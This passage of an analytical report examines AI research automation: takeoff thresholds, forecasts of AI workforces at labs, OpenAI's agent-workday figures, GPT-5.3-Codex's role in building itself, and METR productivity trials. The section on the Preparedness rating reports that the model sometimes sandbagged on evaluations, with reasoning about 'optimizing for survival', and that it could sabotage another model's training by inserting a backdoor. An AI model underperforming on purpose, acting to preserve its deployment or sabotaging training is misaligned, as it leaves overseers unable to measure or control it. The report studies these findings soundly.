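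Cunningham and colleagues include compute in a broader condition. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. This happens when

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the first term at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is the 6.5 index points from the scaling data. The second is the least certain, so they calculate how large it would need to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each additional point on the capabilities index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. The reported fourfold gain at Anthropic, taken at face value and spread over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is only about 9% a point. By this estimate the loop is still too weak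 to sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

The result is sensitive to the disputed rate of efficiency gains. A higher rate means higher returns to research, which lowers the threshold:

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3x (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 4x (Amodei) | 12% |
| 10x (Ho) | 7% |

If Ho's best guess is right and Anthropic's staff are four times as productive, the loop has already passed the threshold. If Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6x is right, the gain is about 3% per point and the loop is far below the threshold in every row. There are reasons to distrust the lowest threshold. Ho himself thinks much of the measured gain comes from larger training runs, which would mean the returns to research are lower than they appear. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they used to. In July 2026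 OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

An acceleration could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already achieves half of what the hardware can do, even perfect automated engineers can only double its efficiency. Once the improvable parts of the process are nearly perfect, the remaining parts limit its overall speed, as the human researcher does in Lambert's use of Amdahl's law.

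Training takes time too. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed to complete each loop rapidly shrinks towards zero. A lab that needs a month to train each new model could still see progress faster than exponential, but not this kind of growth. Two people who co-wrote the economics paper are less reassuring in a note published by METR (2026). They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

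### Why people disagree about a takeoff

After his review, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than before, because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck. He still gave roughly a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. Counted in doublings, that would be more than eight times as fast as 4x a year and about three times as fast as Ball's most extreme numerical case.

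The AI Futures Project member who commented under Part II in Hyperdimensional expects an explosion only at around full automation. The commenter estimates that today's speed-up is below 50%, which is consistent with the 30% implied by Greenblatt's figure.

Under Amdahl's law, the share of work that people still do limits how much automation can speed up research. If people do 20% of the work, the limit is a fivefold speed-up. If they do 1%, it is a hundredfold, and if they do none, this particular limit disappears. So a lab could automate most of its research and see only a modest speed-up, then a dramatic one as it automated the remaining tasks. Modest gains today are consistent with that forecast, but people who expect no explosion would predict them too.

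Nathan Lambert accepts the same law but draws the opposite conclusion, because he doesn't expect the human share to vanish. In Interconnects he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model produces larger improvements than the last, without friction cancelling the gains. He expects "lossy self-improvement" instead, in which models become central to how labs build models, but adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The evidence quoted for this, that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, is weak because patent counts are a poor measure of discovery. Lambert's observations about how labs work are more persuasive.

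Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, but that depends partly on what one measures. In Amodei's coding example, exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in the share of tasks solved. The capabilities index could likewise rise in a straight line while effective compute multiplied every year. For Lambert to be clearly right, the index would have to keep rising in a straight line even as agents took over more of the research.

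The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thought the labs' own methods suggested that the last tasks would take a while. He asked why labs were training so many separate skills into their models, with tasks whose results a computer can check, if they were close to a system that learns as people do. A model that could learn on the job would not need this training. The same question applies to automated research, where no quick test can score a decision about what is worth trying. Patel was "moderately bearish" about the short term for this reason, but "explosively bullish" about the long term.

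## The forecast of AI workforces and what the labs have disclosed

How much automation speeds up research depends partly on how much labour it adds. On 5 February 2026, Ball forecast in Hyperdimensional that "within a year or two" each frontier lab's effective workforce, most of it AI agents, would grow from single-digit thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands. That puts the deadline between February 2027 and February 2028. His wording leaves it unclear whether labs would reach the hundreds of thousands by then or still be growing towards them.

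Growth from 3,000 workers to 300,000 would be a hundredfold increase. If every agent were as good as a human researcher, METR's guess about how well labour substitutes for compute implies that research would run about 13 times as fast on the same chips. If most of the agents only monitored training runs, the effect would be far smaller. Ball puts "workforces" in quotation marks but never explains what makes them "effective", so anyone checking the forecast must first choose a unit for measuring a workforce.

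### How many workers fit in a data centre

One could measure the size of an AI workforce by the number of agents running at once, the hours of human-equivalent work they do, or the money a lab spends running them. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a speculative calculation for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) found that even small changes in method produce very different totals.

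They started with the chips OpenAI used to run its models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s. They estimated that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, processed around 19 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that would take a person an hour. At that rate, the estimate is 2.4 million to 24 million workers. An older method, which divides a lab's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000. Epoch's median estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

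Four months before Ball made his forecast, OpenAI already had the hardware to run far more AI workers than he predicted, by the median estimate. But most of that capacity was presumably serving customers, and GPT-5 could do only some of the tasks that people do. In Ball's scenario, a lab would for the first time give that much capacity to its own research and have agents good enough to use it. Epoch also estimated the combined staff of all the frontier labs at around 10,000, so Ball's starting figure of single-digit thousands per lab probably includes many people who do no research.

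### What OpenAI said it was aiming for

Ball cites only OpenAI's roadmap for numbers of this size. He writes that OpenAI envisions "hundreds of thousands of automated research 'interns'" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years.

OpenAI had announced its goals on a livestream in October 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The "hundreds of thousands" referred to GPUs, the processors used for AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Sam Altman said that the company aimed to run these systems on that many GPUs. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

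Ball's version of OpenAI's goal is wrong, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the number of workers. Epoch's median estimate is about 15 digital workers per chip, so that many GPUs could in principle run millions of interns. The brain-based method gives only one worker for every five chips, and some of the chips would also have to run the interns' experiments. More importantly, OpenAI's goal was about what its system could do, and one capable intern would have met it. Ball's forecast of hundreds of thousands of workers may therefore be based partly on a number of GPUs.

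Ball's dates are also slightly off. Nine months after his essay is early November 2026, but OpenAI's September deadline was less than eight months after it. "About two years" is a fair description of the time until March 2028, but "a fully automated workforce" goes further than what OpenAI said. The company now describes its aim as an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

Ball also writes that agents that build their successors are "an explicit and public milestone" for every frontier lab. OpenAI's dated targets fit that description well. Google DeepMind's position was vaguer. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", as quoted in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

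### Whether OpenAI got its intern

OpenAI declared that it had met the September goal in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026). It defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, and used its own measurements to judge whether it had succeeded.

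The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction a person may give. OpenAI's most relevant evidence comes from tasks its researchers gave to agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

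OpenAI's earlier descriptions of the intern sound more demanding. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported that Pachocki wanted it to speed up human research significantly. A summary of Will Douglas Heaven's later interview with Pachocki, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes a system that could "independently" tackle tasks of a few days. Both are paraphrases, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But an agent that needs help with a day's work could meet the September definition without meeting a strict reading of "independently".

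Human interns also need help, and in July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

OpenAI published more results on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI can reasonably say that it has an intern by its own definition, but these results do not support letting it work unsupervised for several days.

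### Three agent-workdays for every human one

The September post also contained the best public evidence on the size of an AI workforce. As of mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. OpenAI added up its agents' running time and converted the total into eight-hour days. It counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data covered most but not all agent use.

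The ratio comes to about 25 hours of agent time per human workday. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, suggests that the threefold figure may just reflect an AI working 24 hours a day while a person works eight. The ratio is consistent with this, since 25 hours is roughly what one agent per researcher would log by running day and night. But people use agents unevenly, and OpenAI reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more at once.

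At this ratio, a lab with 1,000 researchers has about 3,000 agent-equivalents, and a lab with 5,000 has about 15,000. The larger lab would already have reached the "tens of thousands" in Ball's forecast. To reach 100,000, the larger lab would need a ratio of 20, about six and a half times the August figure, and the smaller lab would need a ratio of 100.

That kind of growth is conceivable before February 2028. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, so the ratio of agent hours to researcher hours more than tripled in under three months. The software developer Simon Willison describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily spending on agents (Willison, 2026). Spending was near zero in February, about $50 in April and $150 in June, then climbed steeply from late July to roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained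 access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the jump could reflect a higher price per token, and growth may slow until the next big release.

OpenAI calculates the spending at API prices, the prices it charges outside developers. Spending varied widely around the median, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. If the top tenth each used at least $7,000 and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940, or about $300 per agent-workday. At that rate, 100,000 agents would cost over $7 billion for 250 working days. That is expensive, but well within the scale of a company that was planning $1.4 trillion of computing power, and OpenAI presumably pays less than API prices to run its own models.

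The same August data can produce very different workforces, depending on the unit:

| How to count | AI workers at a lab with 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|
| Agents running at any moment, if use is even over 24 hours | about 1,000 |
| Eight-hour days of agent runtime | 3,100 |
| Agent spending divided by an engineer's pay ($50–100 an hour) | 1,200–2,400 |
| Agent spending divided by GPT-5's cost for an hour of human work ($1–10) | 12,000–118,000 |

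The last two rows use the $940 average and Epoch AI's rough figures for pay and cost. The last row is the least reliable, because it assumes that agents in 2026 did as much useful work per dollar as GPT-5 did on METR's self-contained tasks. But it means someone could accept all of OpenAI's data and claim either that Ball's forecast had come true or that it was far from coming true.

### Why more work may not mean more progress

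OpenAI's ratio measures how long its agents ran, not what they produced. An agent that spends all night on a bug adds the same hours whether or not it fixes it. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, instead describes the ratio as more than three days of "research output" for every day OpenAI's researchers work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, notes that runtime doesn't measure what the agents produce, such as discoveries, successful experiments or improvements to models.

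Some of OpenAI's other figures measure research more directly. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company also had far more compute by then, which lets people run more experiments even without agents.

A more persuasive sign is that researchers began asking each other for help less often. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team ended the sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they increased to make up for it. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it shows that agents are relieving a real bottleneck and freeing up time for the people who used to help.

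OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, using categories from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the output was mainly code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the output. This fits Ball's view that models are weak at setting research agendas, and suggests that the new workforce consists mostly of engineers and technicians. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

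OpenAI also chooses what to publish, and it has commercial reasons to want a large number. *The work now within reach*, its post about the value of AI to businesses, uses the 3.1 figure to illustrate how more capable models make more work worth doing. Still, OpenAI has been fairly candid. It disclosed how often people had to step in and what its agents did badly, and on the day it released the September figures, Pachocki published an essay saying he hoped for a slowdown. Comparing labs is a harder problem. Anthropic's best-known figure, the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported, is an opinion, so comparing it with OpenAI's 3.1 doesn't show which lab has automated more.

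### Metrics that would make labs comparable

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026 that labs, governments and outside researchers could use to track the automation of AI research. They argue that no single metric is enough, because each can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Six of them bear most directly on the size and usefulness of an AI workforce:

| Metric | What a lab would report | How it could mislead |
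|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and how widely their performance varies | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Distribution of compute | Shares going to training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Customer demand can change the shares |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all research spending | A bigger training run also raises it |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research tasks and on directing or checking AI | Software misses thinking away from a screen |
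| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed for a given test score | Larger training runs may cause part of the gain |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Researchers may understate it |

A lab could fulfil Ball's forecast while hiring more humans. It might employ fewer researchers if a few people with agents could do most of the work, but people can also become more valuable as agents improve, as long as the agents depend on them for something such as research direction.

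Data on how a lab divides its compute would test the forecast more directly, since a vast AI workforce would need a lot of compute to run. If the share used by internal agents grew relative to the share serving customers, that would suggest automation rather than a growing business. OpenAI's experience in August shows why the breakdown matters. After early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so most of the change would not have been visible in the total.

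Three more of the proposed metrics concern ability and productivity. Labs would test AI on research tasks, run trials comparing AI alone with people alone and with mixed teams, and survey staff about how much AI helps them. The other five concern human control:

- how often monitoring catches an AI that researchers have told to sabotage an experiment
- how models behave in tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating to get a reward
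- how many defects AI-generated work contains, and when people find them
- how often AI systems try to subvert real research
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

OpenAI's November report covered some of the same topics, with sections on how researchers spend their time, what they think of AI and how agent use compares with labour costs. To make a ratio like 3.1 comparable, labs would also need to agree on who counts as a researcher and whether an agent waiting for an experiment to finish is working. Publishing the ratio alongside a measure of results, such as compute efficiency, would help. If agent hours grew tenfold and efficiency kept improving at its old rate, the extra agent hours would not be adding much.

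Even a full set of metrics could give little warning of a sudden acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that if a single human task is holding a lab back, automating it could greatly speed up research while barely changing the metrics. Most of the metrics also track automation after it has happened.

Labs will not want to publish all of this. Competitors would learn about their strategy from details of how they use compute, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps release only industry totals. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the data. A lab might exaggerate automation to impress investors or, as Chan and colleagues warn, understate it for fear of government intervention. They suggest that labs could hire outside organisations to collect some of the data, such as staff survey responses, using a standard method.

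## GPT-5.3-Codex: a model that helped build itself

OpenAI's August figures describe a whole research organisation. Six months earlier, the company had explained in more detail how AI helped build a single model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the example at the start of Part II. OpenAI built the model for its coding agent, Codex, and its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026), called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself".

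A model can help create itself because it becomes useful before it is finished. Labs save copies of the weights during training, and a half-trained coding model can already write code. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones and to prepare them for release. OpenAI does not say whether these early versions were saved copies from the same training run or came from earlier runs. Either way, people carried the improvements from one version to the next, so this is recursive self-improvement in Ball's prosaic sense.

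### What the early versions did

OpenAI's research team used Codex for several jobs during training:

- **Monitoring and debugging the training run.** A large run produces a constant stream of measurements and error messages. Somebody has to notice when a chip fails or the model stops improving, and then work out whether the hardware, the code or the data is to blame. A fault that nobody notices for a day can waste a day of computing power.
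- **Tracking patterns during training.** A model's behaviour changes as it learns. Its answers might grow longer, for example, or it might get better at one kind of task and worse at another. Codex helped researchers to follow such changes.
- **Analysing interaction quality.** This means studying how the model deals with the people using it, such as whether it understands a request or asks needless questions.
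- **Proposing fixes.** Codex suggested ways to correct problems. OpenAI does not report how many of its suggestions the researchers adopted.
- **Building tools for researchers.** Codex wrote applications that showed people exactly how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models.

The engineering team used Codex on the harness, the software that passes files and instructions to a model and carries out its commands. When users ran into odd faults, Codex helped find mistakes in how the harness laid out the text the model reads. It also traced the cause of a caching problem. A cache stores text the chips have already processed. If the harness fails to reuse it, the chips repeat the work and users wait longer. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of chips serving customers as traffic rose and fell.

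The model also helped to evaluate itself. During early user trials, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model got done per conversational turn. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often users had to clarify a request, how often they seemed pleased or annoyed, and how far the task had advanced. It applied these rules to all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that the agent was making more progress per turn.

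This is the closest OpenAI comes in the post to measuring productivity, and the model was assessing its own performance. Simple rules can also make mistakes. For example, a rule that counts "great" as praise would misclassify "great, it's broken again". And the report was about how well the agent served its users, so we can't infer from it how much faster OpenAI built the model.

The trials also produced some strange data, because the new model behaved so differently from its predecessor. A data scientist worked with GPT-5.3-Codex to build new software to process and chart the results, and Codex then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes. OpenAI gives no other timing for these jobs and does not estimate how long a person would have taken.

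OpenAI often writes just "Codex", which could mean either the new model or the agent product, which had also run on older models. Some of the help with the training run may therefore have come from GPT-5.2-Codex.

In the examples where OpenAI explains how the work began, a person had a question or had noticed something wrong. Proposing fixes probably took the most initiative, but the model was still responding to a known problem. In none of the examples did the model decide what to research or which experiments should get computing power.

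### Why OpenAI rated it below "High" for self-improvement

On the same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. The company classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding when an ability is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology and chemistry, like its other recent models. It also applied that rating in cybersecurity for the first time, which led to a dispute over whether the release broke California law. But OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach High for AI self-improvement.

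High in that category means a model equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI relied on two tests to rule this out.

The first, Monorepo-Bench, uses a large internal collection of code. The model receives a copy of the code from before a particular change and a description of what the change should do. It then edits the code, and hidden automated tests check whether the edit works. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking.

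The second, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model can inspect the code and the experiment's records, and has to explain what went wrong, such as why a system suddenly performed worse. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex.

The rating is compatible with the launch claim. A mid-career engineer has to handle the whole job, including the problems that hold up a team for a day. An agent can save the team a lot of time by watching logs, fixing routine bugs and drawing charts, even if it can't replace anyone.

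The result on OpenAI-Proof is still surprising. The test measures diagnosis, one of the tasks OpenAI said the model was so useful for, and the new model was no better at it than the old one. One possible explanation is chance, since each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points. The model may also have improved mainly at ordinary debugging, which a test made up of a lab's worst problems would miss. In September, OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions, which was partly why it had moved to a new set of tests. This flaw does not explain why the newer model did worse, though, because unsolvable problems would lower every model's score.

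Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review in his AI newsletter, raised the more worrying possibility that GPT-5.3-Codex might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. He thought it was clearly the better model and wanted OpenAI to look closely at the problems that only its predecessor had solved. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning included "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. OpenAI reports no sandbagging on the two self-improvement tests, so one of the ordinary explanations seems more likely.

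Apollo also told the model to sabotage another model by retraining it, for instance to insert a hidden backdoor. Scored on the best of its ten attempts at each task, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and outperformed human experts. The tasks were short and simplified, and Apollo did not test whether the model could escape detection in a real lab. But the skills for damaging a model through training overlap with those for improving one, so the result suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex had advanced in machine-learning work in ways that OpenAI's own two tests did not detect.

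OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug training and interpret test results, and Mowshowitz did not believe the company had properly considered the risks. He quotes a similar disclosure from Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day. Anthropic had used that model to debug the software that evaluated it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own abilities. That is a reason for independent checks of the results, but it isn't evidence that either model tampered with them.

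OpenAI has since released a model that does reach High capability for self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra came shortly before it, in September, and scored 78% on a new test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments. Experienced researchers had needed hours or days to fix these bugs, but the score was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI is "deploying externally" at High for self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol falls short. The wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier.

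OpenAI released the first public model that it rated as equivalent to a mid-career research engineer about nine months after GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had called instrumental in creating itself. In February, Mowshowitz had predicted that little time would pass between High and "Critical", the next level. GPT-6.2 Astra has been out for less than three weeks, which is too short to test that prediction.

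### How capable the model was

The launch post also includes benchmark results, which show how capable the model OpenAI's staff were using was. The scores below are from February 2026. Mowshowitz gives the Claude Opus 4.6 scores for comparison.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve realistic software problems in four programming languages | 56.8% | 56.4% | No agreed figure |
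| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work through a text command line | 77.3% | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Use a desktop computer by looking at the screen | 64.7% | 38.2% | 72.7% |

In tests, GPT-5.3-Codex improved most at operating a computer, where people score about 72%. It barely improved at solving software problems. On GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, it only matched GPT-5.2.

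GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, but Sam Altman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said it needed less than half as many tokens for the same tasks. If each token takes about the same amount of computing power to produce, a lab could run more than twice as many of these agents on the same chips, which could be as useful for automated research as a higher score.

METR's time horizon gives a better idea of how long a task the model could handle. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

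METR first estimated that GPT-5.3-Codex could finish half of the tasks that take people about 6.5 hours, according to the news site Aigazine. Aigazine mistakenly described the 6.5 hours as the time the model itself would need. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Aigazine also reported METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and the figure for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours.

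Opus 4.6 was probably ahead, but the lower end of its interval is below the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The comparison also can't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex benefited from helping to build itself, because Anthropic was using its own models in development too.

A horizon of 6.5 hours also doesn't mean that OpenAI could hand the model most of a researcher's working day. One typical long task, according to METR, is repeatedly debugging a complex system, which sounds a lot like the work on OpenAI's training run. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The people it pays to do them also know no more about the background than a new hire would, whereas an OpenAI researcher may know the history of the code and which explanations colleagues have already ruled out.

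Most of these measurements are no longer adequate for newer models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable estimates above 16 hours. OpenAI now reports results on newer versions of the benchmarks. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That score can't be compared with the 64.7% from February, which came from a different test.

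### "Early stages" or a self-improving AI?

Ball uses the example with some restraint. In Hyperdimensional he writes that OpenAI "claims" the model helped engineer itself, quotes the paragraphs about the company's research team, and comments, "These are the early stages." He expected the scale of automation to grow considerably within a year. A few lines later he goes a little too far when he writes that OpenAI "has demonstrated" automated research, because the company was describing its own work in a product announcement and outsiders had no way to check it. Ball also doesn't mention the self-improvement rating, which would have helped readers see how early the stage was.

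Some of the press went further. The Hans India's headline, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.3-Codex, a Self-Improving AI Built to Handle Complex Coding Tasks*, could easily make readers think of a program that rewrites itself. On launch day, Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) had already called "Codex built itself" an overstatement, pointing out that other software companies were using AI for similar jobs, such as managing deployments, debugging and handling test results.

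Ars Technica is right about the headlines, but the comparison slightly understates what OpenAI described, because an ordinary software company has no frontier training run to monitor and no successive models whose behaviour it must compare. PCMag's *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped to Build Itself* took the middle position that the model suggested improvements throughout but "wasn't the primary development tool". That may well be true, though OpenAI's launch post does not rank the tools its staff used.

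The case is good evidence that AI was involved in many parts of one model's development, from training to launch, but much weaker evidence that AI made the development faster. OpenAI wrote of "powerful acceleration", and Altman said it was amazing how much faster the company had shipped the model by using it. Many staff described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before. But the company published no estimate of the time saved and no comparison with a similar project without AI. An agent might cut a day's debugging to an hour without changing the release date if the team still has to wait for the training run to finish. It would make more difference by catching a fault that would have forced the team to restart the run.

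Ball predicted that automation would expand, and so far that has held up. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it said that other models had played a significant role in supervising its training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Supervising a run sounds like a bigger responsibility than monitoring and debugging one, but how much bigger depends on whether the models could change the training themselves or only alert a person.

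## Experiments on how much AI speeds up research and engineering

OpenAI's staff could only give impressions of how much time GPT-5.3-Codex saved them. Researchers outside the labs have run experiments that compare work done with and without AI, or at least compare how well AI and people do the same work. These experiments are the best available check on Ball's belief that models are reaching a high level of human competence.

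People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work need checking because they never find out how long the same job would have taken without it. They can also easily forget the time they spent waiting for the AI to reply or tidying up code that works but ignores a project's conventions.

### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning when people may use AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced developers of open-source software. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly allowed or banned AI for that task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

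Those tools are long out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer ones and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February, twelve days after Ball's Part II:

| Developers | Average task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
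| Second trial, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. An 18% cut in task time would let a developer do about 1.2 times as much work. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would require a 75% cut.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because the trial missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even though METR offered them $50 an hour to work on projects they chose themselves. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, and thinks the lower rate also put people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but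 20 without it.

Leaving out a few such jobs can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight ten-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, plus one job that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI would save 26% of the developer's time overall. If the developer keeps the big job out of the trial, METR measures only 10%.

There were also problems with the tasks METR did receive. Some developers left tasks unfinished when METR didn't allow AI on them, and one finished none of those tasks. Others struggled to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR therefore calls the results "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase since early 2025. It believes the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers were probably the heaviest users of AI, and staff at a frontier lab are likely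 to be more like them than like the developers who stayed.

METR has considered running shorter experiments with better pay, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The all-or-nothing design would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to join. In July METR was still citing surveys for the gains from newer tools. Its own survey found a gain of about twofold, and it also cited the fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also asked whether that model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Only four of 18 respondents thought so, which makes it hard to treat the fourfold figure as a measure of how much of their research AI could do.

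### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer than open-source maintenance to the work that 800 of the staff do in Ball's imagined lab. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. They must use eight Nvidia H100 chips but may change the model's design, the training method and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. One of their inventions, a training method called Muon, has since spread widely.

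In an April note, METR (2026) argued that contests like this are useful because their long history shows roughly how much human effort each gain took, and agents can compete under similar conditions. Three months later, METR (2026) made that comparison in dollars.

METR first estimated what an improvement costs when people make it. Two of the most prolific contestants recalled spending between five and 40 hours on each of six records. The total was about 140 hours for a combined gain of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the effort. Its estimates averaged ten hours per 1%, but the contestants' figures suggested this was too low. For one short patch, the model's estimate was about seven hours, but the person who wrote it had spent 40 on reading and experiments. METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to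 match the contestants' figures, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

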